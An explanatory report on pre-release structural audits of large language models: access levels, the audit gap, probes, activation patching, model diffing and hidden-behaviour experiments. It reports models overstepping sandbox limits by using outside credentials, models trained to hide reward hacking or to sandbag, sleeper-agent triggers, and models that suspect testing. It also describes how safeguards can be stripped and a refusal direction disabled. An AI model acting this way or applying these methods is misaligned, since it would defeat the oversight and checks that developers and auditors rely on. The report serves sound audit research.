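# Structural audits of large language models before release, and whether they can catch misuse

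## How language models are built, tested and released

A structural audit of a large language model examines, before release, how the model and its release fit together. It covers the numbers inside the model, the record of its training, the protections around it and the terms on which people can use it. The auditor has more access than an ordinary user, who can only type a request and read the answer. The case for such audits rests partly on incidents in which people, some of them apparently working for governments, used commercial models for hacking, surveillance and propaganda. In 2025, for example, hackers ran an espionage campaign through Claude Code, a programming agent from the American developer Anthropic.

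### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network works through examples, and when it makes a mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand. The weights stay fixed when training ends, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

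Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before and passes the results on, until the last layer produces the output. The weights are the same for every request, but the activations differ with each text and are lost afterwards unless someone records them.

Developers train a model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, sometimes filtering out dangerous material. They then pretrain the model, which learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little tendency to behave like an assistant.

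The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind that people prefer. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers present harmful requests and reward the model for declining them. They then collect the tricks that got past the refusals, called jailbreaks, and train against those too.

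In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of the safety problems of downloadable models, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it later is difficult. Refusal training, which comes after pretraining, therefore mostly teaches a model when to decline a request and leaves the underlying ability in place, so a finished model can usually do more than it readily shows. Research on "unlearning" aims to delete dangerous abilities outright. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this the ideal, but judge it technically elusive so far and possibly too damaging to legitimate uses.

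### Safeguards

Safeguards are everything that stops or detects misuse. Some are in the model's weights, namely trained refusals and any gaps in knowledge left by data filtering. The rest are in the product the developer builds around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Within the product, developers run classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests and answers for signs of harm. They may also monitor the model's activations or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. They check who their customers are, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and ban offenders.

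Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, illustrates how the outer layer works. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), classifiers block high-risk security tasks such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), as well as most biology research. A weaker Claude model then answers instead. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version, and it says the protection is as strong as before. The choice of what to block is therefore partly a product decision, and it cannot be determined from the model's weights.

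None of these layers stops all misuse. Users can still get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues mention a crowd-sourcing effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers respond by combining several safeguards, so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

### Forms of release

A developer can offer a model as a public product, such as a chatbot, or sell access through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. It can also restrict access to organisations it has vetted, or publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes the model open-weight. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the programming interface without giving them the weights.

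A developer can release the same model in more than one form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An examiner who studied only the weights could not tell them apart.

| Form of release | Trained refusals | Filters and monitors | Account checks and bans | Withdrawal |
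|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Hold, except against jailbreaks | Run on the developer's servers | Possible | Possible |
| Programming interface | Hold, except against jailbreaks; customers who may fine-tune can weaken them | Run on the developer's servers | Possible | Possible |
| Restricted access | The developer may relax them for vetted users | The developer may relax them for vetted users | Strongest, since vetting comes before access | Possible |
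| Open weights | Users can remove them by fine-tuning | Users can switch them off | None by the developer | Impossible once copies spread |

The last row differs most from the others. Casper and colleagues note that filters shipped with an open-weight model are trivial to disable, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

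Filtering a whole field out of the pretraining data can protect a model even after an open release, because a user has to teach the model that field before misusing it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It works best for broad domains such as dangerous biology, though one attempt with gpt-oss proved ineffective. Its prospects are less clear for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Not all developers try to make their safeguards hard to remove. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, listed GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3 family among the models with fully released weights and no tamper-resistant safeguards.

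Closed models can leak as well. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards, just as someone who downloads an open model can, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. A competitor can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation, and gain some of the closed model's abilities without its safeguards.

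### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a network very likely in Cambodia used ChatGPT to run a fake dating service and extract money from Indonesian men. The model wrote the advertisements and flirtatious messages because the operators asked for them.

Misalignment is harm or rule-breaking that comes from the model itself, against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Anthropic tested Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain a program. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, and the earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%. This is a mild example of misalignment, since most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox,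 but the models overstepped without any malicious user being involved.

Shah and colleagues make the same distinction based on whether the adversary is the user or the AI. Their definition of misuse also requires that the harm go against the developer's intent. That condition suits a company writing about its own products, but it would exclude cases where a firm builds a model for a security service and is content for the service to use it for surveillance. The wider definition is therefore better where states are involved. The two dangers can also occur together, as when a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help it.

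In *Misalignment or misuse*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that does what people want will also do what people with bad aims want. They think alignment techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. An audit that finds no hidden goals in a model therefore doesn't show how useful the model would be to a hostile government.

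### Attribution to states

An activity is state-linked when someone has attributed it, with a stated degree of confidence, to a government or to people working for one. The developer, which holds the prompts and account records, usually makes the attribution. At OpenAI, an in-house Intelligence & Investigations team does this work. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, the team has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, though not all of them were linked to a state.

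The clues are often modest. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, users posing as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is typical of the mainland but not of Hong Kong. They also worked mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Such evidence points to a country, but identifying an employer takes more, and users sometimes supply that evidence themselves. Another account holder had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which led OpenAI to link that person to Chinese law enforcement.

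Tracing an influence operation to a country does not show that its government ran it. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI judged that one group of users likely worked for a private technology firm with provincial governments in China as clients. A second group used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, it belonged to. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a campaign that originated in Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America without naming the people ultimately behind it. Operators' internal documents can also mislead. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators of the Latin American campaign had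 asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved.

Outsiders can check some of this against public posts, but they cannot see the account logs. The developer also has its own interests. The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 attacked American data centres and OpenAI itself, and the company presents its threat work as a defence of "democratic AI". The findings still deserve to be taken seriously, but these interests are a reason to keep the word "likely" wherever OpenAI used it. The form of release also skews the evidence, because a developer sees only what happens on its own service. Both campaigns used ChatGPT, but OpenAI noted that China's strategy of "cyber special operations", which it had described in February, emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. Known cases probably understate what people do with models that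 nobody monitors.

### What a developer does before release

Before a major release, a developer first runs ability tests, sets of tasks that stand in for dangerous work such as breaking into a network. Shah and colleagues explain that if the model scores below a threshold set in advance, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to do serious harm and needs no special safeguards. If it scores above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and has a red team, a group that plays the attacker, try to defeat them. The team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the defences because a real attacker may put in far more effort. Outside organisations sometimes test too. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies the model. Anthropic's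 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers both because they are two configurations of one model. The developer then decides whether and how to release the model, usually under a safety policy that it wrote itself, and the decision can be contentious. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each new card, accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers over one of the card's threat models for autonomous AI.

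This routine has known weaknesses. Test scores do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use. Some models also express suspicion that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict. Tests can also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that tests tied to public release can prevent abuse through a programming interface, but do little against theft of the weights or misuse by a developer's own staff, both of which can happen before release.

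A more basic difficulty is that misuse needs a user, and a model has hardly any users before release. At that point, an examiner can use the model, its training record, its safeguards and the release plan to try to work out what a hostile person could get the model to do and how hard it would be. The examiner cannot know who will use the model. This raises the question of whether an examination before release could have revealed the misuse that came after it.

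## What a structural audit is and what it is not

The phrase "structural audit" has no settled meaning in AI. In its most natural, narrow sense, it means an inspection of the numbers inside a model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use "structural" in roughly this way when they complain that political and commercial pressures reward "surface-level behavioral proxies over deep structural verification". This sense suits a search for hidden goals, but it is too narrow for assessing misuse, because many of the safeguards are outside the model.

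The wide sense, an examination before release by someone with privileged access, covers four objects:

- the model's internals, meaning its weights and activations
- the training record, which covers the data, the filters the developer ran over it and the examples used in fine-tuning
- the safeguards, from trained refusals to account checks
- the release setup, which includes the form of release, the tools and standing instructions that come with the model, and the rules on who may use it

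An auditor who examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system makes what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call an abstraction error. For example, if a developer guards its public interface well but leaves the stored weights exposed to theft, an audit of the interface alone would understate the risk. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024) gives another example, in which a model has no ability to attack computer systems until a developer puts the documentation for attack software into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every user's request. An auditor who examined only the weights would not see that documentation.

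Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of unreleased models and how its managers make decisions. A structural audit covers only one model and one release, so it can miss a version with different guardrails that the developer builds for a single customer, such as a government agency. This gap is serious where states are involved, unless the auditor treats each such version as a separate release.

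### Levels of access

What an auditor can examine depends on the access the developer grants. The standard terms for types of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access allows fine-tuning and gives full access to the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change in a weight or an input would change the result. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests.

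Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three levels, because an auditor can have complete white-box access without being able to review the training data, or have the documents without being able to prompt the model. Seth and Sankarapu put all access on one scale, with documents just above plain querying. This makes laws easier to compare, but it obscures the case of an auditor who has the weights and knows nothing about where the data came from. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades access to the model and information about it separately, which is clearer.

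The boundaries between access levels also differ between papers. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as requiring something close to white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. A list of what the auditor could do is therefore more informative than the label. Developers can allow white-box work without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their procedures on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model.

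| Object | What the auditor examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Weights, activations, the effect of changing them | White-box or its remote equivalent; grey-box for some checks |
| Training record | Data, filtering methods, fine-tuning examples | Outside-the-box |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitors, account checks | A mixture: permission to switch filters off, direct access to the filters, and documents on their thresholds and error rates |
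| Release setup | Form of release, system prompt, tools, rules on eligibility | Outside-the-box |

Auditing safeguards takes a mixture of methods because ordinary querying doesn't separate their effects. When a harmful request fails, an outside tester often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the answer or the model didn't know it. Casper and colleagues list the inability to study filters separately among the main weaknesses of black-box audits.

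### Governance, model and application audits

An older scheme, proposed by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) in *Auditing Large Language Models*, divides audits into three layers according to what the auditor is judging. A governance audit examines the organisation that builds the model, including its procedures, records and division of responsibility. A model audit examines the model after initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, and continues after the product is in use. Results pass between the layers, so the limits found in a model audit, for instance, inform the audit of a product.

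A structural audit includes the full model audit. It also covers two parts of the governance layer, the record of how the developer built the model and the terms on which people get access, but not the assessment of management. It excludes products that other companies build with the model but includes the developer's own chatbot, which is part of the release.

Mökander and colleagues expect governance audits to help prevent malicious use, because these audits cover licences and controlled access. They suggest that model auditors measure performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Robustness includes resistance to attacks, but none of these measures directly how much a model would help a hostile user. This is another reason for a misuse audit to cover more than the model.

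Two terms in this literature, "white-box" and "narrow", can mislead. Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" for the access a governance auditor needs, which includes facilities, staff and documents. Casper and colleagues would call most of that outside-the-box access. Mökander and colleagues also call an audit "narrow" when it probes a system's outputs and "broad" when it examines the developer's processes. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the terms the same way and gives the EU AI Act, which demands data governance, documentation and logs, as its example of the broad conception. A narrow structural audit, by contrast, examines the model's internals.

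### Evaluation, red-teaming, compliance and monitoring

A structural audit can include behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs, but it also checks things that outputs don't reveal. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures a property, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An auditor might measure a model's hacking ability and then verify that the filter described in the developer's documents is the one that will run in the product.

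Red teams can work with almost any level of access to a model. A team with only a chat window is doing a behavioural evaluation under hostile conditions. With the weights, it can also use algorithms that search automatically for attacks that work. Some of these attacks look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that people searching by hand would be very unlikely to find them.

A compliance audit compares a company or system with a fixed set of requirements. Mökander and colleagues contrast it with a risk audit, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. A structural audit for misuse is mainly a risk audit, since a developer can meet every written requirement and still release a model that helps criminals. In 2023 Mökander and colleagues thought compliance audits alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance, partly because standards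 for language models had yet to emerge. Governments have since written many more rules, though these have problems too.

Monitoring begins after release, so it has the advantage of observing real users. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of audit at this stage. Functional audits check that a system still works as intended, operational audits cover infrastructure such as logging, and safety and security audits test resistance to misuse and attack. An examination before release cannot replace any of these. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

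### Borderline cases

A tester might give a hacking exercise to a reduced-safeguard model, a version whose refusals the developer has weakened or removed. Ordinary users cannot get this version, so the tester has privileged access. But the tester still only sends prompts and reads answers, so Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access. The exercise is a behavioural evaluation. It becomes part of a structural audit when the auditor considers the score alongside evidence about the safeguards on the version to be released.

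A search of the training data for weapons-related texts is structural, even if the auditor never runs the model. Such a search can find material that developers missed. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found overlooked child-abuse material and hateful content in widely used datasets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers also give evaluators an estimate of how much dual-use material, useful for both peaceful and harmful ends, got past the filters. This information is only a clue about the model's abilities, because the model may not have absorbed a dangerous text, or it may work out something dangerous from harmless ones.

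A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. If a probe can detect when the model is treating a request as one to refuse, the finding is structural even in the narrow sense, but on its own it is little evidence about misuse. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a probe can give the same result every time without having found the mechanism responsible for the behavior. They add that an attacker could use the same techniques to locate the refusal mechanism and disable it. An auditor would still need to know whether the refusals survive an attack.

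A review of who may open an account involves no contact with the model, and it is a structural audit only in the wide sense, because it concerns the release setup. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* classes decisions about who gets access to which functions, and when, as "deployment design", and says an audit should precede each widening of access. The eligibility rules are part of the setup and the identity checks that enforce them are safeguards, so an auditor has to look at both. Studying what people do with their accounts is monitoring.

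### The audit gap

In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu applied the idea of access levels to law. They argue that governments now want evidence of properties that outside verifiers cannot check, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Their inventory covers 17 laws, guidelines and other official documents from 13 jurisdictions, plus four entries for comparison.

For each entry they compare two levels of access on a five-step scale, which runs from behavioural through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box to "state-embedded" access, where a state body inspects under its own legal powers. Level A is the access that the accepted evidence assumes. Level V is the access that independent verifiers can get at present. They set V at the highest level that groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely obtained under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The audit gap is the interval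 from V to A. If V is at least as high as A, an outsider can check the claim and there is no gap.

All seven cases that they study most closely have a gap. Singapore's AI Verify programme comes closest to having none, because it tests specified properties such as robustness and bias, which outsiders can check by querying the system.

Seth and Sankarapu's definition of the audit gap is hard to square with their rating of California's SB-53. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report on how they assess catastrophic risks, and it accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence. Outside evaluators can get roughly the access needed to produce such evidence, so by the strict definition there should be little or no gap. Seth and Sankarapu still give the law their worst rating, because they think nobody could establish the underlying safety claims from tests and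 documents alone. Their argument works better if the audit gap is the difference between the access needed to establish an accepted *claim* and the access verifiers have.

Another reason for caution is that Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They also acknowledge that setting V involves judgement, and that lawmakers may have deliberately asked for sound procedures instead of proof, as regulators do in other fields. A developer can fully comply with such a law even if outsiders cannot check the developer's claims about its model.

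### Claims of presence and claims of absence

Seth and Sankarapu regard behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a model has an ability, because a tester only has to get the model to use it. They don't think these tests can show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. Showing that, they argue, requires evidence from inside the model.

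Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. They use sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to its user, to show what internal evidence could add. An auditor could compare many answers to conservative and liberal users and find no difference, but the next question might still produce one. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to either. Even then, the activations might contain this information in a form that the classifiers could not read.

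Work on finding hidden behaviours suggests that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave an automated auditor various tools and measured how often it identified behaviours that they had trained into models. The best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. The experiment tested whether an auditor could find behaviours that were present, so it doesn't show that a model's outputs can establish that a behaviour is absent.

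Seth and Sankarapu agree that the internal methods are immature. They propose a voluntary pilot to test them, and say that if it fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

Hidden objectives usually matter less for misuse, because the user supplies the aim. The relevant claims are about the model's abilities and safeguards. "This model can write a working exploit" is a presence claim, and a successful test supports it. "This model cannot give a skilled attacker much help" is an absence claim, and a developer relies on a claim like this when it releases a model without special safeguards because the scores fell below a threshold. "Nobody can get past these filters" is also an absence claim, and no number of failed attacks can prove it.

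Seth and Sankarapu's table of claims has no row for claims that a model lacks an ability. Elsewhere they accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits on what a model can do, but reject it for assurances that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained some models to underperform on tests and asked a separate team to identify them. The team could not do so reliably from the models' outputs. Probes did somewhat better but also raised false alarms. Brief training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability in every underperforming model, which suggests that permission to fine-tune a model may be more useful than permission to inspect its internals for finding out what it cannot do. However, the researchers warn that underperformance they trained in deliberately may be easier to remove than underperformance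 that arises in other ways.

Auditors can word their conclusions to reflect the limits of an audit. For the lowest of their four levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion from a three-week evaluation: the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". They say that an audit at this level cannot detect abilities that only appear with sophisticated elicitation. Claims about the safeguards and release setup are often easier to settle. An auditor with the right access can confirm that a filter is running or that customers must prove their identity, but neither fact shows that determined attackers will fail.

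Hidden behaviour matters for misuse when someone has tampered with the training. A person who can slip material into the training data may be able to plant a behaviour that only they know how to trigger. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding such backdoors, and that access to the training data helps auditors investigate the risk.

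## Examining a model's weights and internal activations

Planted triggers and hidden abilities may not show up in a model's ordinary answers. An auditor with white-box access can look for them by recording the model's activations, overwriting those activations or comparing them with an earlier version's. Researchers have tried these techniques mostly on models in which they had hidden a behaviour themselves, so that they could check whether the auditor was right.

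### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations carry a particular piece of information. Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a model represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The auditor gathers several hundred requests of both kinds, labels them, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. The activations for each request form a list of numbers, *h*, from which the probe calculates a score:

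*score = w · h + b*

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a separate weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, *b*. Training adjusts the probe's weights, *w*, and the constant until harmful requests tend to score high and harmless ones low. The language model's own weights don't change. The auditor then tests the probe on requests that weren't used to train it.

Probes are usually judged by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off score, the curve shows the share of harmful requests the probe would flag and the share of harmless ones it would flag by mistake. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,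 the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.89. Because AUROC covers all cut-offs together, an auditor who wants to know how many false alarms to expect still has to choose a cut-off and count them.

In a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, cited by Seth and Sankarapu, probes told honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained a separate probe on each layer of several models, using the activations at the end of each answer. On the smallest model, with about a billion weights, the best probe reached 0.999. The researchers then had models answer in eight other styles, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English, to check whether the probes depended on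 features unrelated to honesty. They also retrained probes on four of the styles to test whether the probes' fragility came from the training data.

A high AUROC shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the property, as when harmful requests in the training set happen to be longer. One check is to train a second probe on the same activations with random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first result means little. A low score is also inconclusive, because the model may store the information in a form too complicated for the probe.

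A probe that detects harmful requests doesn't show that the model will refuse them. Seth and Sankarapu mention experiments on reasoning models in which the internal signal for refusal was present early in the reasoning and then dropped sharply before the answer. Someone who read only the answer would see that the model had complied, but not that the refusal signal had been there earlier.

Probes have also detected planted behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers built the probe from pairs of simple exchanges in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and answered yes or no. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as the direction to measure, without using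 examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. However, this test relied on having triggered prompts, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never produce one. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one before release.

### Activation patching

Patching tests whether a part of the model contributes to a behaviour. To study refusal, an auditor might take one request for help with forging a passport and another for help with renewing one. The auditor runs the forgery request and measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing, for instance by comparing the scores it gives to a first word that would begin a refusal and a first word that would begin an answer. Next, the auditor runs the renewal request and stores its activations. The auditor then runs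 the forgery request again, overwrites the activations of one component, such as a single layer, with the stored values, and lets the rest of the network compute as normal. If *M* is the measure of leaning towards refusal, then:

*effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)*

A large effect means the component helped produce the refusal. Some researchers replace the activations with zeros or average values instead of values from another request. Removing a component's contribution this way is called ablation.

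Patching supports a causal claim, which a probe alone cannot do. The claim holds only for the requests and components tested, and the auditor may not have found the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues report that the sets of components researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Networks often have several routes to the same result, so the unidentified components may handle the unusual cases that an attacker would look for. A small effect from patching a component does not show that the component is irrelevant, because another part of the network may have compensated for the change.

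An auditor can combine the two methods by patching only the part of the activations along the direction the probe found. If the answer to the renewal request then moves towards a refusal, the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues cite research by Arditi and colleagues that found a single direction for steering a model towards or away from refusing. Because this mechanism is so simple, it is easy to study and disable.

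### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Developers usually keep copies of a model from different stages of training. An auditor can compare the copy from before safety training with the finished model to see what the training changed. The simplest way is to run the same probe or patching experiment on both. If the direction that signals refusal is readable only in the finished model, it probably arose during safety training.

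In a broader comparison, called model diffing, researchers look for changes without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that breaks activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as software security or flattery. Features that are much more active in the later copy may reflect what the training introduced, and researchers can intervene on them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

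These candidates are often false. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can change the direction in which a model represents an existing feature, and current methods cannot distinguish this from a new feature. The way researchers train some versions of the technique can also make existing features look new. Even a feature that is really new may not affect the model's behaviour. For example, Barez and colleagues note that finding a feature for "confessing previous faults" only in the fine-tuned model does not show that the model uses it, or that the earlier copy could not be steered into confessing.

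A positive result is therefore good evidence that something changed during training, but weaker evidence of what the change does. The method also depends on having a trustworthy earlier copy, because a behaviour planted during pretraining would be in both copies.

### A pilot protocol

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which outside verifiers would try all three methods on a single claim. It has six rules:

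1. The developer states a claim that a verifier can check, in the form "the model reliably does this in that context". Seth and Sankarapu's example is refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier controls the test set.
2. Along with ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three lines of evidence: a probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, a patching result that identifies components without which refusals fall below a threshold, and a comparison showing that the mechanism arose in safety training and not in pretraining.
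3. Before testing begins, the verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, the ablation effect has to be at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and the before/after comparison has to show an increase. The two sides may agree on stricter thresholds but not on looser ones.
4. The verifier reproduces each result in a sealed computing environment, from which neither the weights nor the training data can leave. The verifier uses the developer's published code and records any departure from it.
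5. The two sides fix a limit on computing power in advance, such as one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip. This stops costs from growing and prevents the verifier from searching until something turns up.
6. The verifier publishes a report whether or not the results hold up.

The thresholds are less demanding than they look. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points across prompt sets. An ablation that lowered the rate to 89% would meet the minimum, although the model would still refuse most harmful prompts without the components that supposedly explain its refusals. The AUROC threshold comes from the deception experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and may not suit a probe for refusals.

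Model size is a more immediate limit. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments can already run in sealed environments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching is not yet feasible on models with 405 billion weights or more, because current sealed environments cannot run them without prohibitive overhead. The pilot would therefore start with models much smaller than the largest ones, whose misuse would probably matter most. The before/after comparison also needs the base model, which developers may not want to expose for competitive reasons.

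Critics could say that the pilot would replace one kind of weak assurance with another. Reproducing a probe or an ablation doesn't prove that it found the right mechanism, because a single unit in a network can respond to several unrelated concepts and a model may spread one computation across many units. Regulators might trust the result more anyway because it looks like an explanation. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the most serious objection to their proposal. They reply that no single line of evidence is decisive, and that agreement between three is more convincing than any one of them. They also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to pass by giving it a refusal mechanism that is easy to find but has little effect on whether the model refuses in practice.

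Their reply has two weaknesses. By their own account, the before/after comparison is one of the parts that verifiers can't yet carry out, so for now only two of the three lines of evidence could be compared. The lines also share the developer's code, so an error in it could affect all of them. Still, the verifier's control of the test set is a real protection, and the pilot would at least produce evidence, which nobody has yet, about how often such results hold up when other people test them.

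For misuse, even a completely successful examination would show only that the model's refusals depend on an internal mechanism that safety training created. The mechanism could still fail against jailbreaks, and refusal training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model.

### Experiments in finding hidden behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this objective. In an auditing game, four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to *AuditBench*, three of them found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team that had no access to the training data, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much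 from the data.

Human games are also expensive, and the same players cannot repeat one once they know the answer. *AuditBench*, from February 2026, replaced the players with an automated auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

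| Tools available to the auditor | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
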